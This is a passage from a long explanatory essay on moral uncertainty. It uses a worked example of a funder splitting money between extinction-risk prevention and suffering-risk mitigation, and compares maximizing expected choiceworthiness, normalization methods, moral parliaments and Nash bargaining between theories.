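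Anchors can also conflict when there are more than two theories. Suppose a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge on one theory, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty on another, and a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure on a third. No scale can then give each good the same value in both theories that include it.

### A universal scale

MacAskill and colleagues believe that something like the dollar does exist. They compare choiceworthiness with mass. Most people can make sense of a world in which every object has twice its actual mass, even though the ratios between objects would be the same. This suggests that each object has its mass independently of its relations to other objects. If choiceworthiness is also such a property, it makes sense to ask whether torture would be worse if one theory were true than if another were.

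On this account, *H*/100 − *S* and *H* − 100*S* are different theories, even though they rank everything the same way, and the second is an "amplified" version of the first. The funder then has to decide how likely each version is.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that there can be grounds for favoring one version over the other, even though both recommend the same choices. Their example is Sophie, who used to give the welfare of her family and friends extra value because of her relationship with them, but now thinks that everyone's welfare is equally valuable. She might have decided that relationships add no value, in which case her family matters less than she thought. Or she might have come to see every human being as a kind of relative, in which case strangers matter more than she thought. Her new ranking is the same either way, but she would have had different reasons for each change.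 Different feelings would also be fitting, with disappointment suiting the first change and a sense of connection with strangers suiting the second.

The funder's reasons can help in the same way. A funder persuaded that untroubled beings miss nothing, or that there is no need to create happy people, has lowered their estimate of the value of happiness, which supports a factor near 1. If accounts of torture instead convinced the funder that they had badly underrated suffering, that supports a higher factor. Most of the earlier arguments for giving happiness little weight support a factor near 1, but the appeal to extreme suffering supports a higher one.

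A funder who finds both kinds of argument persuasive might divide their suffering-focused credence equally between the two versions. The average scale factor is then 50.5, and prevention's share under square-root returns falls to about 18 percent. With constant returns, mitigation is the better choice once the amplified version has about 12 percent of the funder's suffering-focused credence, or less than 4 percent of their total credence. In *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2019) finds it somewhat plausible that the comparison with higher stakes will usually determine the result, but he is less comfortable with this when someone's credence in that comparison is very small.

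The average also depends on which theory the funder holds fixed. The calculation above fixes the symmetric theory's values and multiplies the suffering-focused theory's by 1 or 100. If the funder instead fixes the suffering-focused values and multiplies the symmetric ones by 1 or 1/100, the average multiplier is 0.505. That corresponds to a scale factor of about 2, and prevention gets about 90 percent of the budget instead of 18 percent. This is the two-envelopes problem again, one level up. A universal scale would settle the matter in principle, because each version of each theory would have a definite place on it. MacAskill and colleagues would find that place using the ordinary methods of ethics, such as intuitions about particular cases and more theoretical arguments. They also suggest that people should change their existing beliefs no more than new arguments require. A funder moved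 by both kinds of argument may still find that none of this favors one version over the other.

### Comparisons built from choices or desires

Stefan Riedener defends a constructivist account, on which comparisons between theories result from reasonable deliberation about what to do under moral uncertainty and are not facts that hold independently of morally uncertain people. MacAskill and colleagues group him with Jacob Ross, who made a similar suggestion. If someone with 10 percent credence in one theory and 90 percent in another should still follow the first, the difference between the options must be at least nine times as large on the first theory as on the second.

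The funder could use this idea to work backwards to the scale factor. If, on reflection, the projects seem equally reasonable to someone who finds the two theories equally likely, the factor must be 0.84/0.15 = 5.6. If they instead seem equally reasonable at a credence of 20 percent, the factor must be 22.4.

MacAskill and colleagues object that this reverses the order of explanation. Their example is Kate, who has 80 percent credence in common-sense views about spending and 20 percent in Peter Singer's view that she has a strong duty to give to the very poor. It seems that she should donate, but only because it is already clear that much more is at stake if Singer is right. This is a strong objection to the method as an account of what makes comparisons true, but it matters less if the funder only wants a test of consistency. If a factor inferred from one pair of projects gives unacceptable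 answers for other pairs, the funder has reason to rethink it.

*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins 2025) proposes averaging the decision-maker's own desires instead of values taken from the theories. The funder would suppose that the symmetric theory is true and consider how much they want each outcome, then do the same for the suffering-focused theory. Since all the desires belong to one person, they can share a scale even when the theories do not. The method also works for theories that assign no numbers, such as the Ten Commandments.

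One objection is that people may be unable to compare desires they would have under different suppositions. Makins replies that they do so all the time, for example when someone wants to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it rains. A more serious worry for the funder is that desires may be a poor guide to large quantities. In the surveys described earlier, people's answers varied far less than the intensities of happiness and suffering did. A funder may likewise want to prevent a hundred units of suffering only slightly more than to prevent one. Makins also lets self-interest shape the desires, which is reasonable for a private person deciding how to live but harder to defend for a foundation that exists to do good.

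### If no comparison exists

Some philosophers think that moral theories cannot be compared at all. Greaves and Ord explain the worry with two populations, one of 4 people with an average well-being of 50 and one of 16 people with an average of 25. The smaller population is better by 25 on the average view, and the larger is better by 200 on the total view. With equal credence in each view, the larger population seems to have the higher expected value. But multiplying the average view's values by a million leaves all its rankings unchanged, so they could just as well be 50 million and 25 million. The smaller population would then have the higher expected value.

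Makins distinguishes two problems. The Reference Problem is that theories may measure different kinds of thing, such as rights and welfare. The Scale Problem is that even theories that measure the same kind of thing may lack a common unit. Both of the funder's theories measure happiness and suffering, so the Reference Problem hardly arises, but the Scale Problem does.

MacAskill and colleagues answer the skeptics with ordinary examples. People readily understand the statement that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong and now thinks it's outrageous. That statement compares two moral views, and examples like it make it hard to believe that such comparisons never make sense. But they don't help in choosing between a factor of 1 and a factor of 100, and there may be no precise correct factor.

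Carr, in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, is fairly optimistic about finding a common unit, and calls this the "easy problem". The hard problem is how to handle theories that only rank options. Averaging requires numbers, and assigning numbers to such a theory would add information it does not contain. Carr doubts that purely ranking theories deserve any credence. Such a theory could rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, without implying that the gap between donating and bombing is larger than the gap between the two donations. A more plausible theory has some numerical structure but not enough for exact values. Carr suggests representing it with a range, much as Chile's latitude is most accurately given as 17 to 56 degrees south.

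The funder could treat the scale factor this way, as a range from 1 to 100 with no exact value. Prevention would then be better for anyone whose credence in suffering-focused theories was below 5.3 percent, and mitigation for anyone whose credence was above 85 percent. MEC would favor neither project between those thresholds, where the funder's 30 percent lies. This may describe the funder's position accurately, but it doesn't settle how to divide the budget.

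Carr earlier proposed averaging over hypotheses about how valuable each option is, which avoids comparing theories. In the worked example, the funder would give 70 percent credence to the hypothesis that prevention is worth 5.2 times as much as mitigation, and 30 percent to the hypothesis that it is worth a quarter as much. But the funder still needs to know whether mitigation is equally valuable on both hypotheses, and so must still choose a unit.

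### Normalization by range or variance

Normalization sets the scale factor by a rule that doesn't depend on how the theories actually compare. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad, so that all theories have the same range. Suppose the funder can choose prevention, mitigation or doing nothing, which is worth 0. The symmetric values run from 0 to 1.04 and the suffering-focused values from 0 to 0.20. Equal ranges require a scale factor of 1.04/0.20 = 5.2, and prevention and mitigation then tie at a credence of about 52 percent.

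Variance is the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.451 for the symmetric theory and 0.085 for the suffering-focused one. Equalizing the variances therefore means multiplying the suffering-focused values by a factor of about 5.3, which puts the tipping point at about 51 percent. With the funder's 30 percent credence and square-root returns, prevention gets about 76 percent of the budget under either factor.

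Both methods give the same result whether the funder starts with *H*/100 − *S* or *H* − 100*S*. Their rationale, which MacAskill and colleagues call "equal say", is that two theories with equal credence should have equal influence on the decision if there is no fact about which theory has more at stake.

MacAskill and colleagues think that variance captures this better than range does. A theory that values all options equally has no influence on any decision, and they show that standard deviation measures how far a theory is from such indifference. Equalizing ranges also lets some theories dominate. Suppose Sophie has 1 percent credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 percent in a version of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is 10 billion lives of agony. If the ranges over all possible choices are equal, lying is as bad on the first theory as that outcome is on the second. She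 would have to tell the truth to a murderer who was looking for her family. Equalizing variance greatly reduces the absolutist theory's influence, because nearly all options lie at one extreme or the other of its scale.

*Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness* (Leicht, 2023) instead proposes giving each theory the same total number of points, divided among the options. In the example, the symmetric values add up to 1.24 and the suffering-focused values to 0.25, so the factor is about 5 and the tipping point about 53 percent. Leicht argues that this gives theories equal influence and still reflects high stakes, because most of a theory's points can go to one option. However, the totals depend on where each theory's zero is, and many theories have no natural zero.

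The main objection to all these methods is that some theories seem to have more at stake than others. MacAskill and colleagues compare a theory on which only humans count with one on which animals also count. Suppose a world of 100 humans is worth 100 on both theories, and adding 800 animals raises its value to 500 on the second. If both theories must have the same range of values, the 100 humans are worth only 20 on the second. Someone who starts to care about animals would therefore have to care less about people. Similarly, a funder who came to see suffering as far worse would have to value happiness less. MacAskill and colleagues therefore reject normalization as an account of how theories compare, and use it only for theories that aren't comparable.

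### Why an irrelevant option can change the result

Under normalization, the scale factor depends on which options the funder considers. The table adds two harmful projects to the list, one at a time. The first would move one percentage point of probability from the empty catastrophe to the suffering catastrophe, and is worth −1.00 on both theories. The second would move one percentage point from the good future to the empty catastrophe, and is worth −0.99 on the symmetric theory and 0 on the suffering-focused one.

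| Options considered | Tipping point, equal range | Tipping point, equal variance |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and mitigation | 50% | 50% |
| Those two and doing nothing | 52% | 51% |
| Those three and a project that raises the risk of a suffering catastrophe | 77% | 79% |
| Those three and a project that makes the good future less likely | 36% | 39% |

No one would fund either terrible project, but adding the first one to the list of three would make someone with 60 percent credence in the suffering-focused theory switch from mitigation to prevention. That project increases the suffering-focused range sixfold, from 0.20 to 1.20, but only about doubles the symmetric range. Rescaling the ranges to be equal again therefore shrinks the gap between prevention and mitigation more on the suffering-focused theory than on the symmetric one.

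With only two options, normalization always amounts to following the more credible theory. The tipping point would be 50 percent even if prevention's advantage on the symmetric theory were 84 instead of 0.84. Baker considers this insensitivity to stakes unacceptable, and it removes one of the main reasons for preferring MEC to My Favourite Theory.

MacAskill and colleagues tentatively accept that the result depends on the list of options. Voting rules with this feature encourage voters to misreport their preferences, but moral theories cannot do this. However, the person who draws up the list can still manipulate the result. A program officer who favored prevention could change a foundation's decision by adding a terrible proposal to the agenda.

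The alternative is to normalize over every possible option, which keeps the scale factor fixed. MacAskill and colleagues worry that nobody could calculate this factor. For these two theories, though, the ranges can be calculated roughly, because the units come from the best and worst experiences that the same resources could support. A universe devoted entirely to happiness would be worth a large amount *M* on the symmetric theory and *M*/100 on the suffering-focused one. A universe devoted entirely to suffering would be worth −*M* on both. The ranges are 2*M* and 1.01*M*, so the scale factor is about 2. The tipping point is then 74 percent, and prevention gets about 90 percent of the budget under square-root returns. Equal variance would be much harder to apply, because the funder would also have to choose a weight for each possible universe in between.

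### Domination by theories with high stakes

Once two theories share a scale, the one with more at stake can determine the decision even if the funder thinks it is probably false. Greaves and Ord show that this happens systematically in population ethics. As the number of lives at stake grows, MEC increasingly favors the option that is best on the total view, which defines value as the sum of everyone's well-being. If the population is large enough, any credence in the total view above zero is sufficient for this. Their cases include adding a single person, helping people alive today at the cost of a higher extinction risk, and making sacrifices now to settle other planets.

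In an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden, a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. If a unit of total well-being is worth as much as a unit of average well-being, maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) favors the policy unless the funder is more than 99.99999999 percent sure that average rather than total well-being is what matters.

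Greaves and Ord note that the dominant theory may instead be a critical-level view, on which an extra life makes the world better only if its well-being is above a certain level. Other theories can also have higher stakes than the total view in some decisions. The result concerns very large populations, so whether it applies to a real decision depends on how many lives are involved and how the theories compare. Greaves and Ord's rough calculations suggest it is at least very plausible that the result would apply.

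In the worked example, a larger population does not favor either theory, because all the values on both theories grow in proportion to the number of lives. Population size would matter if the funder added a theory on which only people alive now count. MacAskill and colleagues put the expected number of future people at 10 trillion or more, compared with about 7 billion alive when they wrote. If the funder could benefit each person by the same amount, a 1 percent credence that future people count equally would carry over ten times as much weight as a 99 percent credence that they don't count at all. In practice, a grant might help future people far less reliably, so the funder should compare the effects of actual projects instead of relying on this ratio.

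MacAskill and colleagues reject the common view that this kind of domination proves something has gone wrong. Their example is the first atomic test, before which the physicist Edward Teller had raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and destroy all life. Until physicists had done the calculations, that possibility deserved to dominate the decision even though it was unlikely. Nobody would have dealt with it by pretending that the end of the world would be less bad if Teller were right. Makins agrees that domination and sensitivity to stakes are inseparable, but regards domination as a serious problem for MEC.

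The Teller case is more persuasive when a theory has high stakes for a reason than when the stakes come from the choice of scale. Suppose the funder considers scale factors of 1, 10, 100 and so on without end, giving each half the credence of the one before. The average factor is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 10 + ⅛ × 100 + …, and each term is five times the last, so the sum grows without limit. The suffering-focused theory would then determine how the funder spends the budget at any credence above zero. Limiting the factor to between 1 and 100 prevents this, and the implications of larger factors, discussed earlier, are a good reason for the limit.

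Baker argues that there is no general solution to fanaticism. MacAskill and colleagues hope that whatever solves the problem of tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs under factual uncertainty will also work under moral uncertainty. One candidate is a cap on how good or bad an outcome can be. Baker replies that a person may be entitled to cap their own preferences, but cannot impose a cap on a moral theory that has none. On the total view, for example, each extra happy life adds the same value no matter how many already exist. An uncapped theory like this can still dominate the decisions of a funder who gives it any credence.

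### Lexical views

Lexical views, on which suffering can be infinitely bad, are the most extreme case of this problem. Baker considers replacing ordinary infinity with a number system in which infinite quantities can be added and subtracted. This keeps the average defined when there are infinities on both sides. But a small fraction of an infinite quantity is larger than any finite one, so the lexical view still dominates.

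MacAskill and colleagues suggest dividing credence between two ways of comparing the theories. In both, each option gets a pair of scores, and the second score matters only if the first is tied. The lexical view puts suffering in the first score and happiness in the second. The two ways differ in where they put the symmetric theory's values. Putting them in the second score makes the lexical view dominate, while putting them in the first makes a unit of suffering equally bad on both theories, as in the partial remedy described earlier.

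Suppose the funder has 1 percent credence in the lexical view and the rest in the symmetric theory. In the first score, mitigation is better than prevention by 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16 on the lexical view, which contributes 0.01 × 0.16 = 0.0016 to the average. Prevention is better by 0.84 on the version of the symmetric theory that also uses the first score. Prevention therefore comes out ahead again if the funder gives that version more than 0.0016/0.84, or about 0.2 percent, of their credence. That is a modest amount, since there is at least some case for treating suffering as equally bad on both theories.

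This solution works because the symmetric theory can have infinite stakes too, so it won't reassure anyone who objects to dividing effort on the basis of infinite stakes. MacAskill and colleagues also mention treating absolutist theories as only ranking options, then scoring each option by how many others it beats. A lexical view would then have influence in line with its credence, though Carr would object that the scores add numerical information that a ranking doesn't contain.

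## Moral parliaments and bargaining between theories

MEC needs a scale factor, and in the worked example its answer reverses within the plausible range of 1 to 100. Another family of rules avoids scale factors by treating the theories as parties to a negotiation. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) compares this to two friends choosing a restaurant. One prefers Italian food and the other Indian, and they may settle on Mexican without first working out which of them enjoys a good meal more.

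### From Bostrom's parliament to proportional chances voting

In the blog post *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, Nick Bostrom (2009) described the moral parliament, an idea from his work with Toby Ord. Delegates representing different moral theories bargain for one another's support on various issues before they vote. Bostrom presented this as a metaphor that seemed roughly right.

His example is a person with 90 percent credence in egoism, the view that people should pursue only their own interests, and 10 percent in total utilitarianism. The utilitarian delegates can give up their influence on most issues in return for concessions on the few that matter most to them. The person might then donate part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

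Under ordinary majority voting, 90 egoist delegates would have no reason to concede anything to the other 10. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that a proposal with 10 percent of the votes has a 10 percent chance of adoption. In fact, the parliament always adopts the proposal with the most votes, so the person never has to act on the result of a lottery.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, turn this into a procedure:

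1. The delegates negotiate. They can trade votes, propose new options and agree to back a compromise.
2. Each delegate votes for one option, expecting "proportional chances voting", a lottery in which each option's chance equals its share of the votes.
3. The option with the most votes wins.

Expecting a lottery gives even a large majority a reason to bargain, because every vote for an option it hates seems to raise that option's chance of being chosen. Real politicians would soon notice that the lottery never takes place, but these politicians are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they don't notice.

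In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty of her delegates count only human welfare and favor the pie, which she would enjoy most. Thirty also count pigs but not clams, and favor the linguine. Ten count all animals and favor the curry. The other 20 object only to pork. My Favourite Theory recommends the pie. The linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50 percent. But no delegate strongly objects to the curry, so Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose it. They acknowledge that the example has too little detail for a formal answer.

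A different voting rule could change the result. Newberry and Ord point out that My Favourite Theory is a kind of parliament in which the largest party has absolute power. MEC is another, in which delegates honestly score every option and the highest total wins. Choosing the scale factor then means deciding how large a score each delegate may give. Political theorists have not agreed on a best voting rule, and every rule they have studied has some defect.

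### A parliament with 70 and 30 seats

In the funder's parliament, 70 delegates hold the symmetric theory and 30 the suffering-focused one. Suppose the funder must give everything to either prevention or mitigation. The delegates expect a 70 percent chance that prevention will be chosen. Like the weighted coin discussed earlier, this lottery is worth 0.788 on the symmetric theory and 0.095 on the suffering-focused theory. Any change in the chances that helps one group hurts the other, so the two groups have nothing to negotiate about. Prevention wins by 70 votes to 30, and the minority has no effect on the budget.

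Suppose the delegates can also vote on splits. With constant returns, a 70–30 split is worth the same as the lottery on both theories, so neither group has a reason to propose or refuse it. The funder divides the budget 70–30 if the delegates agree to the split, but puts everything into prevention if they vote for their favorites.

Diminishing returns break this tie. In the square-root model, the symmetric delegates would ideally give prevention 96 percent of the budget, and the suffering-focused delegates would give it 6 percent. A lottery between those two budgets is worth about 0.88 on the symmetric theory and 0.12 on the suffering-focused one, whereas a 70–30 split is worth 0.98 and 0.15. Both groups would therefore accept the split. But they would also prefer a 60–40 or an 80–20 split to the lottery, and Newberry and Ord's procedure does not determine which split they would choose.

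### The Nash solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to select one deal from the many that would benefit everyone. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what happens if the parties reach no deal. For each possible deal *A*, it takes each party's gain over the disagreement point *d* and multiplies the gains together:

(*V*₁(*A*) − *V*₁(*d*)) × (*V*₂(*A*) − *V*₂(*d*))

The Nash solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over *d*, among deals that leave neither party worse off than at *d*. When the total gain is the same, it favors equal gains. For example, gains of 4 and 4 have a product of 16, while gains of 2 and 6 have a product of 12.

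Nash proved that only this solution satisfies four axioms, which Kaczmarek and colleagues consider plausible for bargaining in good faith:

- *Scale invariance.* Changing the unit or the zero point of one party's values does not change the deal.
- *Pareto optimality.* No available alternative is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
- *Symmetry.* Parties with the same values and the same disagreement point do equally well.
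- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen does not change what they choose.

Rescaling a theory's values does not change which deal is chosen. Multiplying every suffering-focused value by 100 makes the suffering-focused gain from every deal 100 times as large. Every product of gains also grows 100-fold, so the same deal still has the largest product. The funder therefore gets the same answer from *H*/100 − *S* as from *H* − 100*S*. Adding a constant to a theory's values has no effect either, because it cancels when the disagreement value is subtracted.

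A bargaining approach has to take credences into account, and there are two ways to do so. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise each theory's gain to the power of its credence, so the funder would maximize (symmetric gain)^0.7 × (suffering-focused gain)^0.3. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave the product unweighted and use the credences to set the disagreement point.

### What happens without a deal

When the sale of a house falls through, the seller keeps the house and the buyer keeps the money. Moral theories have no such position to fall back on, so the funder has to choose one for them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three possibilities:

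- *Random dictator.* A lottery selects one theory, with chances equal to the credences, and the funder follows it.
- *Anti-utopia.* Each theory gets the lowest value it assigns to any option under consideration. The calculation below ignores options that are worse than another on both theories.
- *Doing nothing.* The funder does not spend the money.

Kaczmarek and colleagues add a fourth, the proportional split, which gives each theory a share of the budget equal to the credence in it and spends that share on the project that is best according to that theory. The table shows how much of the budget prevention receives when the only other project is mitigation and returns are constant.

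| Disagreement point | Symmetric value | Suffering-focused value | Prevention's share, weighted product | Prevention's share, unweighted product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | 0.788 | 0.095 | 70% | 70% |
| Anti-utopia | 0.20 | 0.05 | 70% | 50% |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 86% | 55% |
| Proportional split | 0.788 | 0.095 | 70% | 70% |

The unweighted product makes little sense when the disagreement point is anti-utopia or doing nothing, because the credences have no influence. Under the weighted product, a disagreement point of doing nothing favors prevention, because even spending the whole budget on prevention leaves the suffering-focused theory better off than spending nothing.

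The proportional split is the basis of Kaczmarek and colleagues' Moral Marketplace Theory. Each theory has an imagined representative who owns a share of the money equal to the funder's credence in that theory. Representatives can spend their shares as they like or sign contracts with one another that benefit everyone involved. If prevention and mitigation are the only projects and returns are constant, no contract would benefit both representatives, so one spends 70 percent of the budget on prevention and the other spends 30 percent on mitigation. This supports the proportional splits that some funders already use.

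In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd explains why the disagreement points in the table agree partly by coincidence. Suppose someone has 60 percent credence in a theory that favors global health, and by that theory the value of health spending grows with the square root of health's share of the money. A guaranteed 36 percent for health is then as good as a 60 percent chance of everything, since √0.36 = 0.6. Under the random dictator and anti-utopia versions of the weighted rule, the health theory's representative settles for half the money. Under Lloyd's version, which also begins with ownership, health keeps its 60 percent. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should lose money because its returns diminish.

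Dividing resources in proportion can be absurd if nobody checks whether the separate allocations work together. In one of Kaczmarek and colleagues' examples, giraffes and canaries are trapped in two flooding mineshafts. Using all the bricks to block one shaft saves the animals inside it, but if the bricks are divided between both shafts, all the animals die. Similarly, if two research centers each need 80 percent of a funder's budget to open, splitting the budget 70/30 means neither opens.

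For choices like these, Kaczmarek and colleagues give the representatives lottery tickets instead of money. Each representative's chance of winning the right to decide equals the credence in their theory, and the representatives can sign contracts with each other before the draw. In the mine, a fair lottery between blocking one shaft and blocking the other is worth 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Leaving both shafts open saves some animals in each and is worth 16 on the first theory and 8 on the second, so the representatives agree to leave both open.

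### Adding hybrid work

So far, bargaining has given the funder little more than a reason to divide the money, but it becomes more useful when a project has value on both theories. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that spending the whole budget on hybrid work raises the chance of the good future by 0.74 percentage points, and lowers the chance of a suffering catastrophe by 0.17 points and of the empty catastrophe by 0.57 points. On the symmetric theory, this is worth 0.0074 × 99 + 0.0017 × 100 ≈ 0.90. On the suffering-focused theory, which gives the good future a value of zero, it is worth 0.17.

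| Use of the budget | Symmetric | Suffering-focused |
|---|---|---|
| All prevention | 1.04 | 0.05 |
| All mitigation | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 70% prevention, 30% mitigation | 0.788 | 0.095 |
| All hybrid work | 0.90 | 0.17 |

Hybrid work is neither theory's favorite, so the proportional split stays the same. But if both representatives move all their money to hybrid work, the symmetric one gains 0.112 and the suffering-focused one gains 0.075.

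They could also move most of the money and keep some for their favorites. The Nash product shows whether they should.

| Deal | Symmetric gain | Suffering-focused gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hybrid work | 0.112 | 0.075 | 0.0084 |
| 80% hybrid, 20% prevention | 0.140 | 0.051 | 0.0071 |
| 90% hybrid, 10% mitigation | 0.042 | 0.078 | 0.0033 |

Spending everything on hybrid work gives the largest product of any allocation, so it is the Nash solution. The parliament reaches the same result if its delegates can choose only one of the three projects. Both groups prefer hybrid work to the lottery they expect, so all 100 delegates vote for it. If they knew a simple majority would decide, the 70 symmetric delegates would choose prevention.

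The choice of disagreement point now matters much less. With the unweighted product, all four disagreement points put all effort into hybrid work. With the weighted product, anti-utopia and doing nothing still give that result, while the random dictator and the proportional split put about 80 percent into hybrid work and 20 percent into prevention.

Kaczmarek and colleagues consider the difference between the two products unimportant for their purposes, but the unweighted product has an old problem: its allocation depends on how finely theories are divided. Suppose the funder replaces the symmetric theory with two nearly identical versions, each with 35 percent credence. The unweighted product then counts the symmetric gain twice, and prevention receives about 15 percent of the budget instead of nothing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's weights prevent this, because raising a gain to the power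 0.35 twice and multiplying the results is the same as raising it once to the power 0.7.

Lloyd suggests another way to choose a deal, for theories whose treatment of risk does not fit Nash's mathematics. It considers only deals that harm neither representative and that nobody could improve for one without harming the other. Each representative ranks these deals, and the method compares them by the lower of their two rankings and picks the highest. In the example, this is the midpoint between the two sides' favorite acceptable deals, which gives about 77 percent to hybrid work and 23 percent to prevention. Every version puts most of the money into hybrid work.

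### Does MEC neglect compromises?

Newberry and Ord argue that MEC tends to recommend extreme options and has trouble finding compromises. Whether it does so here depends on the scale factor, *s*. Hybrid work beats prevention when its advantage on the suffering-focused theory outweighs its disadvantage on the symmetric one:

0.3*s* × (0.17 − 0.05) > 0.7 × (1.04 − 0.90), or *s* > 2.7.

It beats mitigation when 0.7 × (0.90 − 0.20) > 0.3*s* × (0.20 − 0.17), or *s* < 54.

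Under MEC, hybrid work is therefore the best option for any factor between about 2.7 and 54, including the factor of about 5 that results from giving both theories the same range. Prevention is best with a factor of 1, scoring 0.743 against about 0.68, and mitigation is best with a factor of 100.

Newberry and Ord plot each option as a point whose coordinates are its values on the two theories. Options that MEC ranks equally lie on a straight line. MEC can therefore never select a compromise below the line joining the two extreme options, and it selects one slightly above that line only for a narrow range of scale factors.

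The first part of this argument is weak when the funder can divide the money. A compromise worth 0.60 on the symmetric theory and 0.12 on the suffering-focused one falls just below the line. An even split between prevention and mitigation is worth 0.62 and 0.125, which is better on both theories, so bargainers would reject the compromise too.

The second part is correct. A compromise worth 0.80 and 0.10 is slightly better on both theories than the 70–30 split, and Moral Marketplace Theory gives it more than 97 percent of the budget, but MEC recommends it only for factors between about 11 and 14. So MEC rarely recommends weak compromises, though it recommends a strong one like hybrid work across a twentyfold range of factors. A funder who is confident that the factor is close to 1 has reason to refuse even the strong compromise, because it gives up a large symmetric benefit for a smaller suffering-focused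 one. Bargaining is more attractive to a funder who doubts that anyone can make that comparison.

### When theories cancel each other's spending

Kaczmarek and colleagues' *Procreation* case shows what can go wrong if the representatives never talk to each other. Jane is giving away her savings and finds two theories equally likely. On total utilitarianism, she should fund a fertility program so that more happy people exist. On anti-natalism, the view that creating people gravely harms them, she should fund contraception. Both theories also give some value to bed nets that protect children from malaria. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the shares for fertility, contraception and malaria, the values are:

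- Total utilitarianism: 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m*
- Anti-natalism: −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*

If Jane divides her money equally between fertility and contraception, the two programs cancel out and the result is worth 0 on both theories. If she gives everything to bed nets, the result is worth 3 on both. Yet each representative acting alone would do better by funding its favorite program, whatever the other did. Derek Parfit called this an "Each-We Dilemma". The representatives can solve it by making a contract, and the Nash solution is to spend everything on bed nets.

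The deal changes when the credences are unequal. Plant imagines one representative with £1,000 for saving lives and another with £1 for reducing the population, and suggests that the first might accept a little opposition rather than compromise. But they could compromise on just part of the money. If each moved £1 to a project they both like, both would be better off. In Jane's case, with 70 percent credence in total utilitarianism, the Nash solution gives about 66 percent of the money to bed nets, 34 percent to fertility and nothing to contraception.

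The funder could face a mild version of this conflict. In the pessimistic variant of the worked example, the good future contains 6 units of suffering and prevention slightly raises the chance of a suffering catastrophe. Prevention is then worth 0.89 on the symmetric theory and −0.10 on the suffering-focused one. A 70–30 split is worth 0.68 and −0.01, so on the suffering-focused theory, the mitigation money does not quite offset the harm from prevention. Hybrid work would be worth about 0.87 and 0.13. Both representatives now have much more to gain from it, and MEC also recommends it with a scale factor of 1.

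Unlike Jane's anti-natalist, the suffering-focused representative would not spend money undoing the other side's work. Even in this variant, moving one percentage point of probability from the good future to the empty catastrophe is worth only 0.05 on the suffering-focused theory, while mitigation is worth four times as much.

### Small worlds

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise the objection that a bargain can depend on how many decisions the parties consider at once. In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reducing extinction risk or to helping homeless people. She finds total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory equally likely. On the common-sense theory, killing is seriously wrong, but helping homeless people is only slightly better than reducing extinction risk. On the utilitarian theory, killing one is only slightly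 better than letting two die, but the choice of donation matters a great deal.

| Jenny's choice | Utilitarian value | Common-sense value |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats the two decisions separately, the theories conflict on both. The Nash solution is to toss a fair coin each time, which has an expected value of 0 on each theory. If she considers the decisions together, each theory's representative can concede the issue that matters less on that theory. Jenny then lets two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, which is worth 9 on both theories.

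A foundation can lose out in the same way by setting its budget at one meeting and its grant conditions at another. The suffering-focused representative might care more about requiring alignment researchers to guard against near misses than about a few percentage points of the budget. The symmetric representative might accept that condition in return for more prevention spending, but only if they negotiate both issues together.

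Considering every decision of a lifetime together would solve the problem in theory, but nobody could do it. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that a person's options are the plans they can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on one of four combined plans, so she should consider the two choices together. By the same standard, a foundation should bargain over a whole year's program, and perhaps several years. They add that normalized versions of MEC also give different answers when people group decisions differently. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers normalization, but MEC with a fixed scale factor avoids the problem if the value of one decision does not depend on the other.

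Lloyd extends bargaining across time. In one example, the representatives of two equally credible theories each control half of a 100-unit budget this year and half of another 100-unit budget next year. On the first theory, a project available only this year is worth 10 per unit spent. On the second, a project available only next year is worth the same amount. If each representative spends its own share each year, the result is worth 750 on both theories. If the first representative directs the whole budget this year and the second directs it next year, the result is worth 1,100 on both.

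The funder's views may change before the second year of such a deal. Lloyd would then have the funder work out what the representatives would have agreed to at the start if the funder had held today's credences and evidence all along, and carry out the part of that agreement that applies now. An old bargain therefore doesn't commit the funder to spending a large amount on a theory that has lost most of its credence.

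### Cycles and disagreement points that move

Newberry and Ord acknowledge that a parliament can make inconsistent choices. Suppose that, of three equally credible theories, one ranks A above B above C, another ranks B above C above A, and the third ranks C above A above B. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A funder who compared two proposals at a time could keep replacing one with another indefinitely.

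The worked example has only two theories, so the larger group would win every such vote and no cycle could form, but one could if the funder added a theory that is neutral about creating new people. Considering all the proposals together prevents cycles but makes the negotiation harder to work out. Newberry and Ord also cite a result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, which implies that any rule for handling uncertainty has at least one of three faults: it lets tiny chances of enormous stakes dominate, it is too timid about large gains, or it ranks options inconsistently. Keeping extreme theories from taking over may therefore require accepting some inconsistency.

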